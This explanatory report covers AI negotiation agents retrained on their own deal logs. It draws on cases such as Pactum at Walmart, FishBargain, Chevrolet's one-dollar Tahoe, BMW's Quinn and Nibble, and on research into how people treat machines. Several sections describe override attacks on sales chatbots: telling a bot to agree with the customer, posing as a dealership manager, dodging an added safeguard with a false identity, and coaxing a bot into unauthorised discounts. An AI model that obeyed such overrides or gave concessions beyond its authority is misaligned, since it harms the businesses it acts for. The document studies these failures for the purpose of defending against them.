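# Retraining negotiation agents on logged deals when people learn to exploit them

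## Bargaining agents, deal logs and the retraining loop

A negotiation agent is software that bargains on behalf of a firm or a person. For a long time, such agents mostly traded numerical offers with each other in research competitions. Conversational language models have made it practical for agents to bargain with suppliers and shoppers in plain text. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), a trade-press report, describes agents that already negotiate supplier contracts and close deals at scale.

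Each of these deals is logged, and a company that wants a better agent can train the next version on the deals the last one made. But customers learn too. Suppose they discover that threatening to leave reliably lowers the price. The log fills with low-priced deals, a new version trained on it may hold firmer, and customers look for another tactic that works. It is an open question whether this cycle settles down, and whether the result would favor the company or its customers.

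### Prices, limits and concessions

Someone selling a second-hand camera wants at least $200 for it, and a buyer will pay at most $300. Those limits are their reservation prices, and the $100 between them is the surplus, which a deal divides. At a price of $240, the seller gets $40 of the surplus and the buyer gets $60. Neither knows the other's limit, so they spend much of the negotiation trying to find it out or to mislead the other side about their own.

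If the seller lists the camera at $320, hears an offer of $180 and drops to $280, that $40 move towards the buyer is a concession. Many business deals have several terms, such as price, delivery and days until payment, so they need a more general definition. *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation* (Keskin, Buzcu and colleagues, 2026) counts an offer as a concession when it is worse for the party making it, and better for the other side, than that party's previous offer. When a deal has several terms, a new offer can also be better for both sides, which is impossible when only the price can change. For example, a supplier short of cash might cut its price in return for faster payment.

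Either party can also walk away. If the buyer's limit were $180, no price would suit both, and leaving would be the right choice. But if the buyer with the $300 limit leaves because the seller refuses to go below $310, they lose the $100 they could have shared. A tough bargainer therefore tends to gain more per deal but close fewer deals.

### What a deal log holds

The deal log stores the messages from each past negotiation, the offers from each side, and the outcome, which is either a final price or no deal. Pactum, whose agents negotiate with suppliers for large firms, says in *Meet the Team Behind the AI Agents Redefining Enterprise Negotiation* that its platform documents every step from first contact to final agreement, including the data and strategies behind the agent's moves. For consumer deals, *FishBargain* (Kong, Han and colleagues, 2025) collected 11,130 real haggling conversations,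 averaging 12.1 turns each, from Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace in China.

No log of this kind contains the counterpart's true limit. (The counterpart is the person on the other side of the bargain from the agent.) A buyer who took the camera at $240 might have gone to $300 or might have balked at $241, and the entry looks the same. This gets in the way of something as basic as scoring a deal. Kong and colleagues measure how far the final price lies between the seller's floor and the list price, which for the camera gives (240 − 200) / (320 − 200), or one third. The seller's actual share of the surplus was 40%, but computing that takes the buyer's limit. (They describe a higher score as better for the buyer. By their own formula it is better for the seller.)

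The log also leaves out the people who never returned. If a supplier found the agent insulting and took next year's business elsewhere, the log does not record that loss, even as a failed negotiation. Suppliers who never responded in the first place also leave little trace. Pactum's *Enterprise procurement, already autonomous* reports 80% supplier engagement at the manufacturer Honeywell. If engagement means answering the agent at all, the log contains at most an unanswered invitation for one supplier in five.

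### Fine-tuning on past deals

A language model gets its general abilities from training on an enormous body of text, which sets the billions of numerical weights that determine its output. Fine-tuning adjusts those weights by continuing the training on a smaller, specialised collection. Developers can fine-tune on a deal log in two broad ways. They can select conversations that ended well and train the model to reproduce the agent's side, or they can score every conversation by its outcome, such as profit, and train the model to favour the moves that went with high scores. The second method is called offline reinforcement learning when it uses only stored records, with no new bargaining. *AgreeMate* (2024), an early attempt to teach language models to haggle, tested 21 models against one another in 52 pairings, over 30 scenarios taken from Craigslist listings. Rewriting an agent's instructions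 leaves the weights unchanged, but it is easily confused with fine-tuning because vendors tend to call both "learning".

### The loop

Put together, deployment and retraining form a cycle with four steps.

1. The company deploys an agent, which bargains with people. This version is the logging policy: its choices shape what goes into the deal log.
2. People adapt. By luck, by practice or from one another, some find out what makes the agent give way.
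3. The company retrains the agent on the log. The new version may concede less, open more aggressively or mislead more, a change known as hardening.
4. People adapt again, to the new version. They may push harder, find another trick or leave, and whatever they do goes into the next log.

Suppose the camera seller's agent takes $15 off whenever a buyer claims to have seen the same model cheaper elsewhere. As buyers learn about this, more of them make the claim, and the average price falls from $260 to $250. In the logged deals, giving the discount is associated with lower profit, so if the company now retrains the agent for profit, the new version learns to ignore the claim. It also refuses the discount to buyers who really had seen the camera cheaper, and some of them buy it there instead.

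Retraining need not push in that direction. If the company had trained the agent to imitate every conversation that ended in a sale, the agent would have learned from a log full of discounted sales to give the discount at least as readily as before. The effect of retraining therefore depends heavily on what developers ask the new version to learn from the old one's record, and companies tend not to publish this.

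### Supplier negotiation at Walmart and similar firms

*Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) lists three agents already used in real markets: Walmart's supplier negotiator, the shopping bot Nibble, and the FishBargain system on Xianyu. Walmart's negotiator, which has the longest public record, comes from Pactum, a company founded in Estonia in 2019.

Most of what is known about the design of Pactum's agent comes from interviews. Kahn (2021), in *This A.I. startup is saving Walmart and other big companies millions*, reports that Pactum's negotiation experts first take the client through a list of questions about what it wants on price, delivery and payment dates, which of these it would trade for which, and what it will not accept. The agent then chats with each supplier, asks questions to learn the supplier's priorities, and looks for the package worth most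 to the client that the supplier will still find satisfactory. One technique is to make several offers at once, all equally good for the client, and infer the supplier's preferences from the one it chooses.

Pactum's co-founder Martin Rand told Lyons, in *Using AI to Reach Agreement*, that the part of the system that talks to suppliers followed rules, and that language models were used only for background analysis. His reason was that a supplier can talk a language model into revealing the secrets of the firm it represents. The interview is undated, and its publisher, Docusign, is an investor in Pactum. By 2025 the description had changed somewhat. Rand's successor as chief executive, Kaspar Korjus, told ITKeyMedia that language processing interprets what suppliers write while separate decision logic picks the tactics.

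The most specific results come from a three-month pilot at Walmart Canada with small suppliers of goods such as carts and fleet services. According to Talking Logistics' *Negotiating With A Chatbot* (2023), which summarises a Harvard Business Review article, the agent reached agreement with 64% of suppliers against a target of 20%. Negotiations took 11 days on average and saved Walmart 1.5% of the spending involved. Later figures are more favourable but less specific. Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* repeats a figure of 3% average savings at Walmart from Pactum, which sells the software, and Pactum's current customer page gives a typical range of 1% to 7%. None of these accounts compares the agent with human buyers working on similar suppliers, and most of the numbers come from Pactum itself. They are decent evidence that suppliers will close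 deals with an agent, but weak evidence of how much better the agent does than a person would.

The agents have since gained more authority. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) reports that Walmart now lets AI settle replenishment terms for frequently purchased, low-margin items without human approval.

No public source shows whether Pactum refits a model's weights to its deal log, how often it might do so, or what outcome it would train for. Its executives talk as though the agents learn. Rand called every negotiation "an A-B test that improves the next", meaning a trial of one tactic against another, and had told Kahn much the same in 2021. Revilla and Saenz report that at the shipping company Maersk the AI got better prices after more rounds with the same supplier, but they give no figures and don't explain how this happened. By Pactum's own description,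 the client's staff make the adjustments. They review logged outcomes, refine the strategies and change the settings.

A company that keeps whichever tactics did best in last quarter's log has a feedback loop even if it never fine-tunes its agent. It is just as exposed as a company that does fine-tune to suppliers who have learned how those tactics work.

### FishBargain on Xianyu

Xianyu's sellers are mostly individuals clearing out their homes. They are often offline when a buyer writes, and most are not very good at haggling. According to *Design and Impact of a Chat Assistant for E‑commerce Negotiation and Greeting*, an undated engineering post by Xianyu Technology, 30% to 40% of all chat on the platform is about price. FishBargain negotiates prices with buyers on the sellers' behalf.

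Kong and colleagues built their agent from three parts. The first extracts the buyer's offer from the conversation, which takes some care because "20% off" and "$200" can be the same bid. The second is a language model that is prompted to consider how the buyer might respond and then chooses the next move from a list of seven, such as proposing a price, countering or refusing to go lower. The system pairs the move with a randomly chosen style of talk, such as humour or a warning that the item may sell soon. If the move needs a number, the program draws one at random within bounds based on the buyer's latest offer and the seller's minimum price. The third part, also a language model, writes the message.

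In an automated evaluation, the full system closed deals in 69% of conversations and a plain language model in 55%, with OpenAI's GPT-4o judging whether a deal had happened and at what price. Adding only the price reader to the plain model raised its rate to 68%, so most of the gain in closed deals seems to come from getting the numbers right rather than from strategy. Prices averaged about 15% of the way from the seller's floor to the list price, against 5% for the plain model. Kong and colleagues write that thousands of Xianyu sellers have tried FishBargain, but they publish no sales figures from that trial. The engineering post reports a 4% gain in completed sales over a control group, but for a different, simpler chat assistant.

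Kong and colleagues don't describe any retraining. They collected conversations between human buyers and sellers, and used them to extract the styles of talk and build the dataset. A follow-up from Alibaba, *Evaluating Multi-Turn Bargain Skills in LLM-Based Seller Agents* (Wang, Chong and colleagues, 2025), used 10,000 more real dialogues to build a test of whether models can tell what a buyer is after. Xianyu does reuse its logs in at least one other way. Its technology chief told Fan (2024), in *Alibaba used goods trading platform ramps up AI efforts*, that the platform's AI can answer buyers using sellers' earlier replies to similar questions. Whether FishBargain's own deals feed back into FishBargain is not public.

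### Measured steps and inferred ones

No published study appears to follow a single deployed agent through all four steps. The existing evidence covers the steps separately and comes from different agents and different people.

The deployment of negotiation agents is documented. In a laboratory experiment by Fu and colleagues, participants who had to propose a split of 100 points offered less to a GPT-based agent than to another human. This does not show that people learn a commercial agent's weak spots and exploit them, and there is little field evidence beyond anecdote. Rand recalled that staff at a large supplier were using a spreadsheet formula to answer Pactum's agent and wondered why they shouldn't build their own bot.

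The evidence that training hardens agents shows large gains, but it comes from simulated bargaining. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), training raised a seller agent's share of the surplus from 5% to 70%. It also ended the agent's habit of selling below cost, so an agent can concede less simply because it has stopped making mistakes. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) covers the buyer's side. Against a simulated seller who begged for a quick sale, the trained buyer took 70% of the surplus in the deals it closed, compared with 42% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. However, it closed only 77% of its negotiations, compared with 89% for GPT-5.4. Neither result comes from retraining on logged deals with people. It is plausible that a log of exploited deals would harden an agent in the same way, but this is an inference.

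Researchers have also measured how people respond to a tough agent, but not to one made tough by retraining. In *Brave new procurement deals*, Herold, Heller and colleagues (2025) instructed a chatbot buyer to be either competitive or collaborative. The competitive version won bigger discounts, but the people playing suppliers trusted it less and adopted more of its insistent language. Any claim about how these people would bargain with the next version, or how their behaviour would affect the log used to train the version after that, is also an inference.

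The study by Keskin and colleagues comes closest to the full cycle. Their robot negotiated with 66 people and, in one of two conditions, kept updating its reading of each person's face during the bargaining. With the updates, it got better deals for itself and drew more concessions. But it learned only from faces within a session, and its bargaining strategy stayed the same, so participants never faced a version retrained on the deals they had made.

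## What counts as exploiting a bargaining agent

A low price in a deal log can mean that the buyer haggled well or that the buyer exploited a fault in the agent. A company that retrains on the log needs to tell these deals apart so that it can remove the fault without treating every good haggler as a cheat.

Exploiting a bargaining agent means using a weakness in it to get a concession its owner would not have approved. Suppose the camera seller's agent starts from the $320 list price and takes $15 off every time a buyer mentions a scratch on the case. A buyer who mentions it once pays $305, which the owner would probably find fair. A buyer who mentions the same scratch six times pays $230. That is still $30 above the seller's floor, so checking the price against the floor would not reveal a problem. But the owner's approval depends on the reason for a concession as well as its size. The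 owner might happily have sold at $230 to someone with a better offer from another shop, but would not have approved six discounts for one scratch.

Here, a weakness is a tendency to make mistakes that a competent person doing the same job with the same information would not make, such as forgetting which discounts one has already given. People have weaknesses too, and a charming customer can talk a tired salesperson into a bad deal. The comparison is only meant to keep ordinary persuasion out of the definition.

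Neither question can be answered from a deal log. Owners write down a minimum price and perhaps a list of permitted discounts, but seldom which reasons for a discount they would accept, so someone has to read the conversation afterwards and judge.

### Haggling, bluffing and overriding the agent

A buyer who opens at $180, ignores three counteroffers and gets a camera for $225 is haggling hard, not exploiting the agent. The buyer got that price through patience, and the owner may dislike it but would still rather have sold than not.

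Exploitation can be hard to distinguish from ordinary bargaining. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that when language models bargained over deals with several terms, the opening offers shaped the final agreements more than what each side valued. Opening offers sway people too, but if they sway an agent far more, a customer who opens low is profiting from a weakness without doing anything unusual. Only a comparison with human sellers would reveal that weakness.

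Lying about one's budget usually falls outside the definition too. A buyer with a $300 limit may swear they can't go above $230, but human sellers often hear such bluffs and can't check them either. It can count as exploitation when the agent accepts a claim that a competent seller would have questioned.

Some early examples come from *Negotiating with LLMs* (Schneider, Haag and Chandra Kruse, 2023), in which visitors at a public event tried to buy a used car from ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5. The model was told to negotiate hard and that similar cars sold for $10,000 to $50,000, and it opened at $45,000. About 60% of the 41 negotiations ended in a deal, at an average price of about $21,700. A quarter of the participants failed to get below $30,000, while about one in ten got below $10,000 and one got the car for free.

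Participants got some of the lowest prices by inventing defects and circumstances, which the model accepted without question, and others by telling it to abandon its role. Schneider and colleagues call the first a "reasoning hack" and the second "prompt hacking". The distinction is still useful, but the one-in-ten rate is a poor guide to what would happen in a shop today. The model is old, and participants had every reason to play around because they weren't spending real money.

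Prompt hacking of this kind is an instruction override, a message that tries to replace the task the owner gave the agent, for instance by posing as someone with authority over it. A successful override meets both conditions for exploitation, but it deserves its own label in a log because the customer has not really bargained, so the resulting price is not evidence of how firmly the agent negotiates. Training the agent to hold out for more money may leave it just as vulnerable to overrides while making it tougher on customers who do haggle.

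An agent can also make a bad offer without being manipulated. A customer who accepts it in good faith has not exploited the agent. A customer who notices a misplaced decimal point and hurries to accept comes closer to exploiting it, but the log entries for the two deals may be identical.

### The Chevrolet dealer's one-dollar Tahoe

In December 2023, a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, had a ChatGPT-based assistant on its website, and people began posting on X what they had got it to agree to. The Decoder's *People buy brand-new Chevrolets for $1 from a ChatGPT chatbot* collects several of these posts. In one, Chris Bakke told the assistant to agree with the customer's statements, and it then agreed to sell a 2024 Tahoe for one dollar and called this a legally binding offer. The article describes no completed sale, despite its headline.

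Another user, Colin Fraser, posed as a manager of the dealership and got the price of a 2020 Trax reduced from $18,633 to $17,300, with extras such as a weekend at a resort included. The dealership added a safeguard, but someone got around it with another false identity, and the chat went offline.

Both customers used overrides, which would not have worked on a human salesperson. The log could show two sales if a program reads the outcomes from the conversations, as GPT-4o did when Kong and colleagues evaluated FishBargain, but it would show none if the outcomes come from the dealership's sales records.

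The one-dollar entry is less troublesome than the Trax entry because any sanity check would reject it. The Trax entry shows a 7% discount after some back and forth, which looks like an ordinary car sale. The numbers don't show that the customer was posing as the manager. An agent that learns to imitate this conversation may give discounts to anyone who claims authority.

### The small firm's 80% discount

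In February 2026 the owner of a small British firm asked for legal advice on Reddit after the firm's website chatbot promised a customer 80% off. That anonymous post is the only source for the story. According to dev.ua's retelling, the chatbot was meant to help visitors and take order details. The customer talked it into a 25% discount, bargained that up to 80%, and then ordered £8,000 worth of goods.

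Hinojosa, in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, adds that the customer spent an hour persuading the bot, which generated a discount code to go with its promise. The ordering system rejected the code, so the customer paid a deposit and put the code in the comments. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit, and the customer threatened to sue.

At least on the owner's account, this is exploitation without an override. The bot had no authority to give any discount, let alone 80%, and a competent human assistant would have said so in the first minute.

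Whether the firm owed the customer anything is a separate question. Hinojosa distinguishes actual authority (what the owner permitted) from apparent authority (what the owner led a reasonable customer to believe), and argues that firms should generally be liable for what their bots promise. A deal can therefore count as exploitation because the owner would not have approved it, yet still make the firm liable because the customer could reasonably believe in it. A customer who pressed for an hour to get the discount, and then watched the code fail, has a weaker claim to have believed in it than someone who simply asked and got an answer.

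The order came with a deposit, so a log that closes each entry when an order arrives would record a completed sale at 80% off. The cancellation came later and may be stored in a different system. If developers train only on conversations that ended in a sale, they teach the next version to repeat the mistake. If they train for profit, the entry counts as a loss of thousands of pounds that the firm never suffered. The log should include the order's final status to prevent both errors.

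### BMW Toronto's Quinn

*BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3* (Edelstein, 2026) retells a case that CBC News reported in June 2026. Zack Giacomelli, facing a large repair bill, asked the BMW Toronto dealership to buy back his 2021 X3. A chatbot called Quinn texted him some questions about the car and offered C$27,162.79, exactly what he still owed on it. A salesperson then phoned to say that Quinn was a chatbot, the offer was an error, and the dealership would pay at most C$20,000. After CBC contacted the dealership, it honoured the original offer. Its sales manager said an employee's miscommunication had led the bot to treat the loan balance as the price the dealership was willing to pay.

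Here the agent was the buyer, so its mistake was to pay too much. Giacomelli did not know he was dealing with a bot, and the inflated figure came from the dealership's side, so he was not exploiting it. According to The Autopian's *BMW Dealership Honors Terrible Deal Made By Its AI Chatbot*, he also countered with C$28,000, and Quinn replied that it "sounds reasonable". Asking for a little more is ordinary haggling, though a human buyer would have asked why the price was going up. The OECD's *BMW Toronto AI Chatbot Offers Incorrect Buy-Back Price, Causing Customer Harm*, an AI-written entry in its incident monitor, likewise classes the case as a malfunction that hurt the customer.

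Because the dealership honoured the offer, a log could show a purchase at C$27,162.79, reached quickly and with a satisfied seller. The deal would count as a success by deal rate or speed but as a loss of about C$7,000 by profit, and the transcript would not necessarily show the cause. An agent retrained on that loss might learn to offer every seller less, but would still repeat the mistake the next time a loan balance ended up in the wrong place.

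The log also doesn't record what the customer knew. Someone who had read about Quinn and set out to get the same kind of offer from a similar bot would be exploiting that bot, and their messages might look just like Giacomelli's.

Companies may end up honouring more of their bargaining agents' mistakes. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong information its chatbot had given about bereavement fares. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts, regulators and insurers are making businesses pay for made-up answers from their chatbots. Each bargaining error that a company honours enters its log as a completed deal.

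### Nibble and the public price comparison

Nibble, a British startup's haggling bot, has resisted manipulation better. *To get a discount from this mattress company* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) describes how the London software engineer George McGowan tried to get a £940 mattress for £500 by telling the bot to ignore its instructions. The bot refused and made a counteroffer, and McGowan eventually paid £870, a discount of 7% to 8%.

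McGowan's post about this spread widely. Nibble's co-founder Jamie Ettedgui told 404 Media, for its article *AI Hell Is Begging a Chatbot for a $5 Discount*, that the post brought a spike of users. Ettedgui said some of them tried their own tricks and none worked. This is the vendor's own account, and anyone who succeeded had a reason not to report it. One commenter guessed that the shop sets the price limits outside the language model, which would explain the bot's resistance.

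The users who could not fool the bot compared discounts instead. One reported that the lowest price they could get was £862. McGowan told Quiroz-Gutierrez that people would probably start sharing guides to getting the best price, and wondered how that would work out for the seller.

Buyers who tell each other what they paid are not exploiting the bot under the definition used here. If the shop chose the bot's limit, it approved every sale above it. But a shop uses a haggling bot partly to avoid giving everyone the same discount. Once buyers know that £862 is possible, they can all hold out for it, and the shop is back to a blanket discount. The shop would never have chosen that result, even though it approved each sale. A definition applied to one deal at a time doesn't cover this, even though sharing prices could affect the company's income more than any trick.

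The log would show later buyers opening lower and waiting longer, but not the post that taught them to do so. McGowan's entry would look much like the Chevrolet Trax one, with some talk, a discount of around 7%, and an agreement. Developers would have to read both transcripts to learn that the Trax discount came from a false identity and McGowan's from a bot doing what the shop wanted.

### Why untuned language models give way

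Overrides explain only some of these cases. The British firm's bot gave in after an hour of conversation, and a model can give in under less pressure. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a Claude model named Claudius ran a small shop for the company's staff. Employees cajoled it over Slack into handing out many discount codes, and it gave away some items, including a tungsten cube. It did not reliably learn from these mistakes.

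Nobody had given Claudius extra training on bargaining. Two studies with matched human data show how models without such training bargain when nobody is trying to trick them.

Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, recruited 216 people to trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each player started with ten chips of each colour. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everyone, and each player had a private value between 10 cents and a dollar for every other colour. Players took turns proposing swaps, three each, and could earn their gains as real money. The researchers then replayed the same starting positions with groups of language models and with groups of a purpose-built Bayesian program that updated its estimates of the other players' values after every trade.

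In the version with three colours, GPT-4o groups captured 62% of the possible gains and human groups 59%, a difference too small to be meaningful. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro captured 42% and the Bayesian program 80%. But an accepted proposal earned GPT-4o 44 cents on average, compared with $1.21 for a human proposer and $3.17 for the Bayesian program. In those trades GPT-4o gave away almost 1.8 chips for each one it asked for, while people swapped roughly one for one. Qian and colleagues also describe the language models as accepting most offers. The models often committed their chips early and then could not take a better trade later.

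The equal totals offer limited reassurance, because when everyone in a group is generous, each player gets back from the others roughly what it gives away. A GPT-4o seller would not get as much back from a less generous customer. The researchers never mixed people and models in one group, so their result doesn't show how much a person could take from a model, or whether they would try. Both models date from 2024.

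In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had four small OpenAI models bargain over a house. The asking price was $240,000, the seller's limit was $225,000 and the buyer's was $235,000, so an even split meant $230,000. Each model played both sides in 100 negotiations, and the human results came from an earlier experiment with the same house. The two sides wrote freely in one format and exchanged only numbers in the other.

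| Bargainers | Median price, free text | Median price, numbers only | Seller's share of the surplus (free text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | $230,000 | 50% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | $228,000 | 35% |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | $226,000 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 | 0% |

Two of the models typically sold at the seller's limit. When messages were free text, sellers from three of the four models often revealed that limit early, against their instructions. Removing the conversation barely changed the prices, so the buyer's friendly language can't be the main cause of the low prices.

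Shah and colleagues also estimate an "anchor" for each side, the midpoint of a curve fitted to all of that side's offers. They describe it as an opening offer, but it is probably better read as a midpoint, since the human buyers' anchor in free text was higher than the human sellers', which would make little sense for opening bids. The model sellers' anchor was between $226,500 and $228,000, close to their limit of $225,000, and the model buyers' anchor was exactly at that limit. A buyer who pays that price takes the entire surplus, so the weakness in these negotiations was mostly the seller's, although Shah and colleagues treat the buyers' anchor as a failure to bargain.

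GPT-4.1-mini's tendency to give in also changed with the prompt. When the researchers added alternatives, time pressure and details of the house to the prompts, its median price rose to between $230,000 and $233,800. The median was $232,500 both when the seller had the stronger position and when the seller had the weaker one. GPT-4o-mini stayed at $225,000 in all six scenarios. A change in instructions can turn a model that gives away all the surplus into one that keeps most of it, without making the model any better at judging when to yield.

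Why untuned models tend to concede is less certain than the habit itself. Qian and colleagues suggest three causes, none of which they tested:

- Developers train these models on cooperative dialogues, where avoiding friction earns a reward.
- The models get no feedback on outcomes during the task, which may encourage cautious and passive replies.
- They may have learned to avoid unequal results, and so make generous offers to reach agreement quickly.

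The first explanation seems the most convincing. A general-purpose assistant learns to help whoever is typing, so when it works for a seller, it may help the buyer, who is the one typing.

*Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) cites supply-chain research by Kirshner and colleagues in which language models bargained much like people but were more inclined to agree. This made the deals more efficient but less equal.

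Better models may fix part of this. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compares language models in supply-chain bargaining with the theoretically rational outcome. It finds that more capable models realise more of the available surplus and more reliably avoid contracts that leave them worse off than no deal. Shah and colleagues conclude that bargaining does not improve with better models, but their evidence is thin because it comes from four small models from one company.

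But avoiding bad contracts is only part of bargaining well. When Cosentino and colleagues told models what the other side wanted, the models reflected this accurately and early in their reasoning but did not reliably get better deals. A company that deploys such a model may make sales at low prices from the first day, many of them to customers who simply named a price that the model accepted.

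## Whether people learn to take advantage of machines

If a company's deal log is full of cheap sales, people may have learned how to beat its agent, or they may just be treating it less generously than they would treat a person.

The claim that people are less generous to machines from the start is different from the claim that they get better at exploiting a machine with practice. In the LMU press release *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*, the philosopher Ophelia Deroy says people will use a robot selfishly once they realise it will cooperate no matter what. "Realise" suggests learning, but people played each game only once in the study she was describing.

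The retraining loop depends on the second claim, that buyers learn over time. If buyers offered the camera seller's agent $10 less than they would offer a human seller from the day it launched, the whole log would reflect that, and one retraining could adjust for it. Buyers who learn are harder to adjust for because their offers keep changing. The average price might fall while the agent stays the same, so the early part of the log would no longer describe the buyers the next version will meet.

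A company could look for signs that customers are learning to exploit its agent by keeping the agent unchanged and tracking prices over time. But prices might fall only because word had spread and attracted customers who haggle harder. Following the same customers from one deal to the next is better, although those who did well are more likely to come back, which could bias the results.

### Less generosity from the first move

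*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) provides the best-known evidence for the first claim. In its experiments, people played simple games for money against either a person or an AI. In the Trust game, the first player can stop at once, which gives both players 30 points, or pass the decision to the second player. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and 100 points for themselves with nothing for the first player. A point was worth two cents, so betraying a trusting partner earned an extra 60 cents.

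75% of second players chose the even split when a human had trusted them, but only 34% did when an AI had. The researchers also ran three games in which both players chose at the same time.

| Game and role | Can a player gain by betraying a cooperative partner? | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | No | 74% | 78% |
| Trust, second player | Yes | 75% | 34% |
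| Prisoner's Dilemma | Yes | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | Yes | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | No | 86% | 80% |

In the two rows marked "No", the difference between human and AI partners was too small to be meaningful. In Stag Hunt, a player who betrays a cooperative partner earns more than the partner but less than they would have earned by cooperating. If people mainly wanted to beat the machine, they would have betrayed it there too, but few did.

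Distrust doesn't explain the gap either. Among second players in the Trust game, 83% expected the AI to cooperate and 79% expected a human to. Participants also reported feeling guilty about exploiting people but not about exploiting AI.

Karpus and colleagues call this behaviour "algorithm exploitation", but it differs from exploiting a weakness in a bargaining agent. Trusting the other player was not a mistake on the AI's part, since most people in the same position did so too. Each game was also played only once, so participants had no chance to get better at it. The study is good evidence that people feel freer to take from a machine than from a person, but it did not test whether they learn how to do so.

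Later work suggests that the motive to exploit machines may be more consistent than the behaviour. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2024) had 402 people play a Prisoner's Dilemma with partners labelled as humans or bots. Participants cooperated with 52% of the humans and 49% of the bots, a difference that could be due to chance. But in 41% of the betrayals of bots, participants had expected their partner to cooperate, compared with 30% of the betrayals of humans. In the rest, they had expected to be betrayed themselves.

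### Bargaining with an AI, or someone labelled as one

These games offer two choices and no haggling. Two experiments from 2026 come closer to a negotiation.

Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, had people divide 12 points in groups of three. The final analysis included 2,234 participants. Any two players could make a deal and leave out the third. Every player was a person, but the screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", and players could not see their own label. In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned about 73 pence per round and those labelled Human about 88 pence, a gap of about 18%.

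The gap started with the first offer. When players labelled Human faced one opponent with each label, they offered the "human" 3.3 points on average and the "AI" 2.4. Players labelled AI showed the same bias. Other players left the supposed AIs out of deals somewhat more often, but about 71% of the earnings gap came from worse terms in the deals that included them.

The instructions told some groups that the AI was acting for a human, as a shop's agent does, and told others that it was acting for itself. The gap was 15 pence per round in the first case and 16 pence in the second. There was little sign that people were kinder to an AI acting for a human, though the researchers couldn't rule out a modest effect.

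Fu and colleagues had 78 participants in Osaka bargain over 100 points with either another person or a real AI agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The first player made an offer, which the second could accept or answer with a counteroffer. If the first player refused the counteroffer, they made a final offer. Each new stage cut the value of the first player's points by 40% and the second player's by 60%.

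The rules strongly favour the first player. If both players cared only about money, the first could demand nearly all 100 points at the last stage, when they would be worth 36 to the first player. The second player would therefore have to offer 60 points at the middle stage, which would also be worth 36 to the first player (60% of 60), and would keep 40. Those 40 points would be worth only 16 to the second player at that stage, so the second player should accept an opening offer of 16.

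Almost nobody offered that little. First players offered the agent 38.2 points on average, which was less than the 41.7 they offered a person but still far more than they had to. They proposed an even split 27 times to people and only 9 times to the agent.

When the agent made the offer, how often people accepted an uneven split depended on who got the agent's earnings. The agent nearly always offered 40 points, and people accepted 86% of its uneven offers, about the same share as they accepted from other people. In a third condition, participants knew that their own pay might come from what an AI agent had earned against somebody else, which implied that their decisions might affect another participant's pay. They accepted 98% of uneven offers in that condition. They also made the agent slightly higher offers, but this difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for participants'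 characteristics.

The opposite results on human beneficiaries may be less contradictory than they look. Godazgar and colleagues only described a human behind the AI, while Fu used a payment rule that could cost somebody real money. Fu also found the difference mainly in whether people accepted an offer, while Godazgar's main result reflects the whole negotiation.

### Where the gap shrinks or disappears

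People's willingness to take advantage of machines seems to vary between countries. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) reran experiments using the Trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma with 600 people in Japan. Participants cooperated with the AI as much as with humans, and felt similarly about exploiting either. The researchers had predicted that people in Japan would also take advantage of the AI, though perhaps less than Americans did.

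Japanese customers may still treat an agent less generously. In Fu's experiment, students in Osaka offered less to GPT-5.4. That experiment used a different game and a newer kind of AI, so it doesn't refute the earlier finding, but it suggests that country alone doesn't determine how people treat an agent. The American half of the earlier comparison also reuses the data from 2021, so the study doesn't confirm the American result a second time.

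The gap may also depend on what people can see. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) had groups of three people and one program contribute to a shared pot for ten rounds. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.5 and split it four ways, so players got back only 0.375 of each token they put in. Some programs always gave their full 100 tokens, some matched the group's average and some gave nothing. Labelling the program as AI changed people's contributions by less than five tokens, and the program's strategy also made little difference.

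However, participants saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell which member was giving everything away. People can't easily take advantage of a generous machine if they don't know it is generous. A customer haggling one-on-one, by contrast, sees every concession the agent makes.

Conversation can also affect how people treat a machine. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), people played repeated Prisoner's Dilemma games with a chatbot based on GPT-5.2. They cooperated in 49% of rounds when they couldn't talk to it and in 84% when they could chat before each game, and this effect did not fade with experience. With chat before every round, people cooperated slightly more with the chatbot than with another person, although the difference was of borderline statistical significance. The study did not include human pairs who couldn't talk, so it can't show whether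 people treated the silent chatbot worse than they would have treated a silent person.

An older experiment points the other way. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) reports that in a 2019 study by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, bots were better than people at getting others to cooperate in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but lost this advantage when the researchers told participants they were playing with bots.

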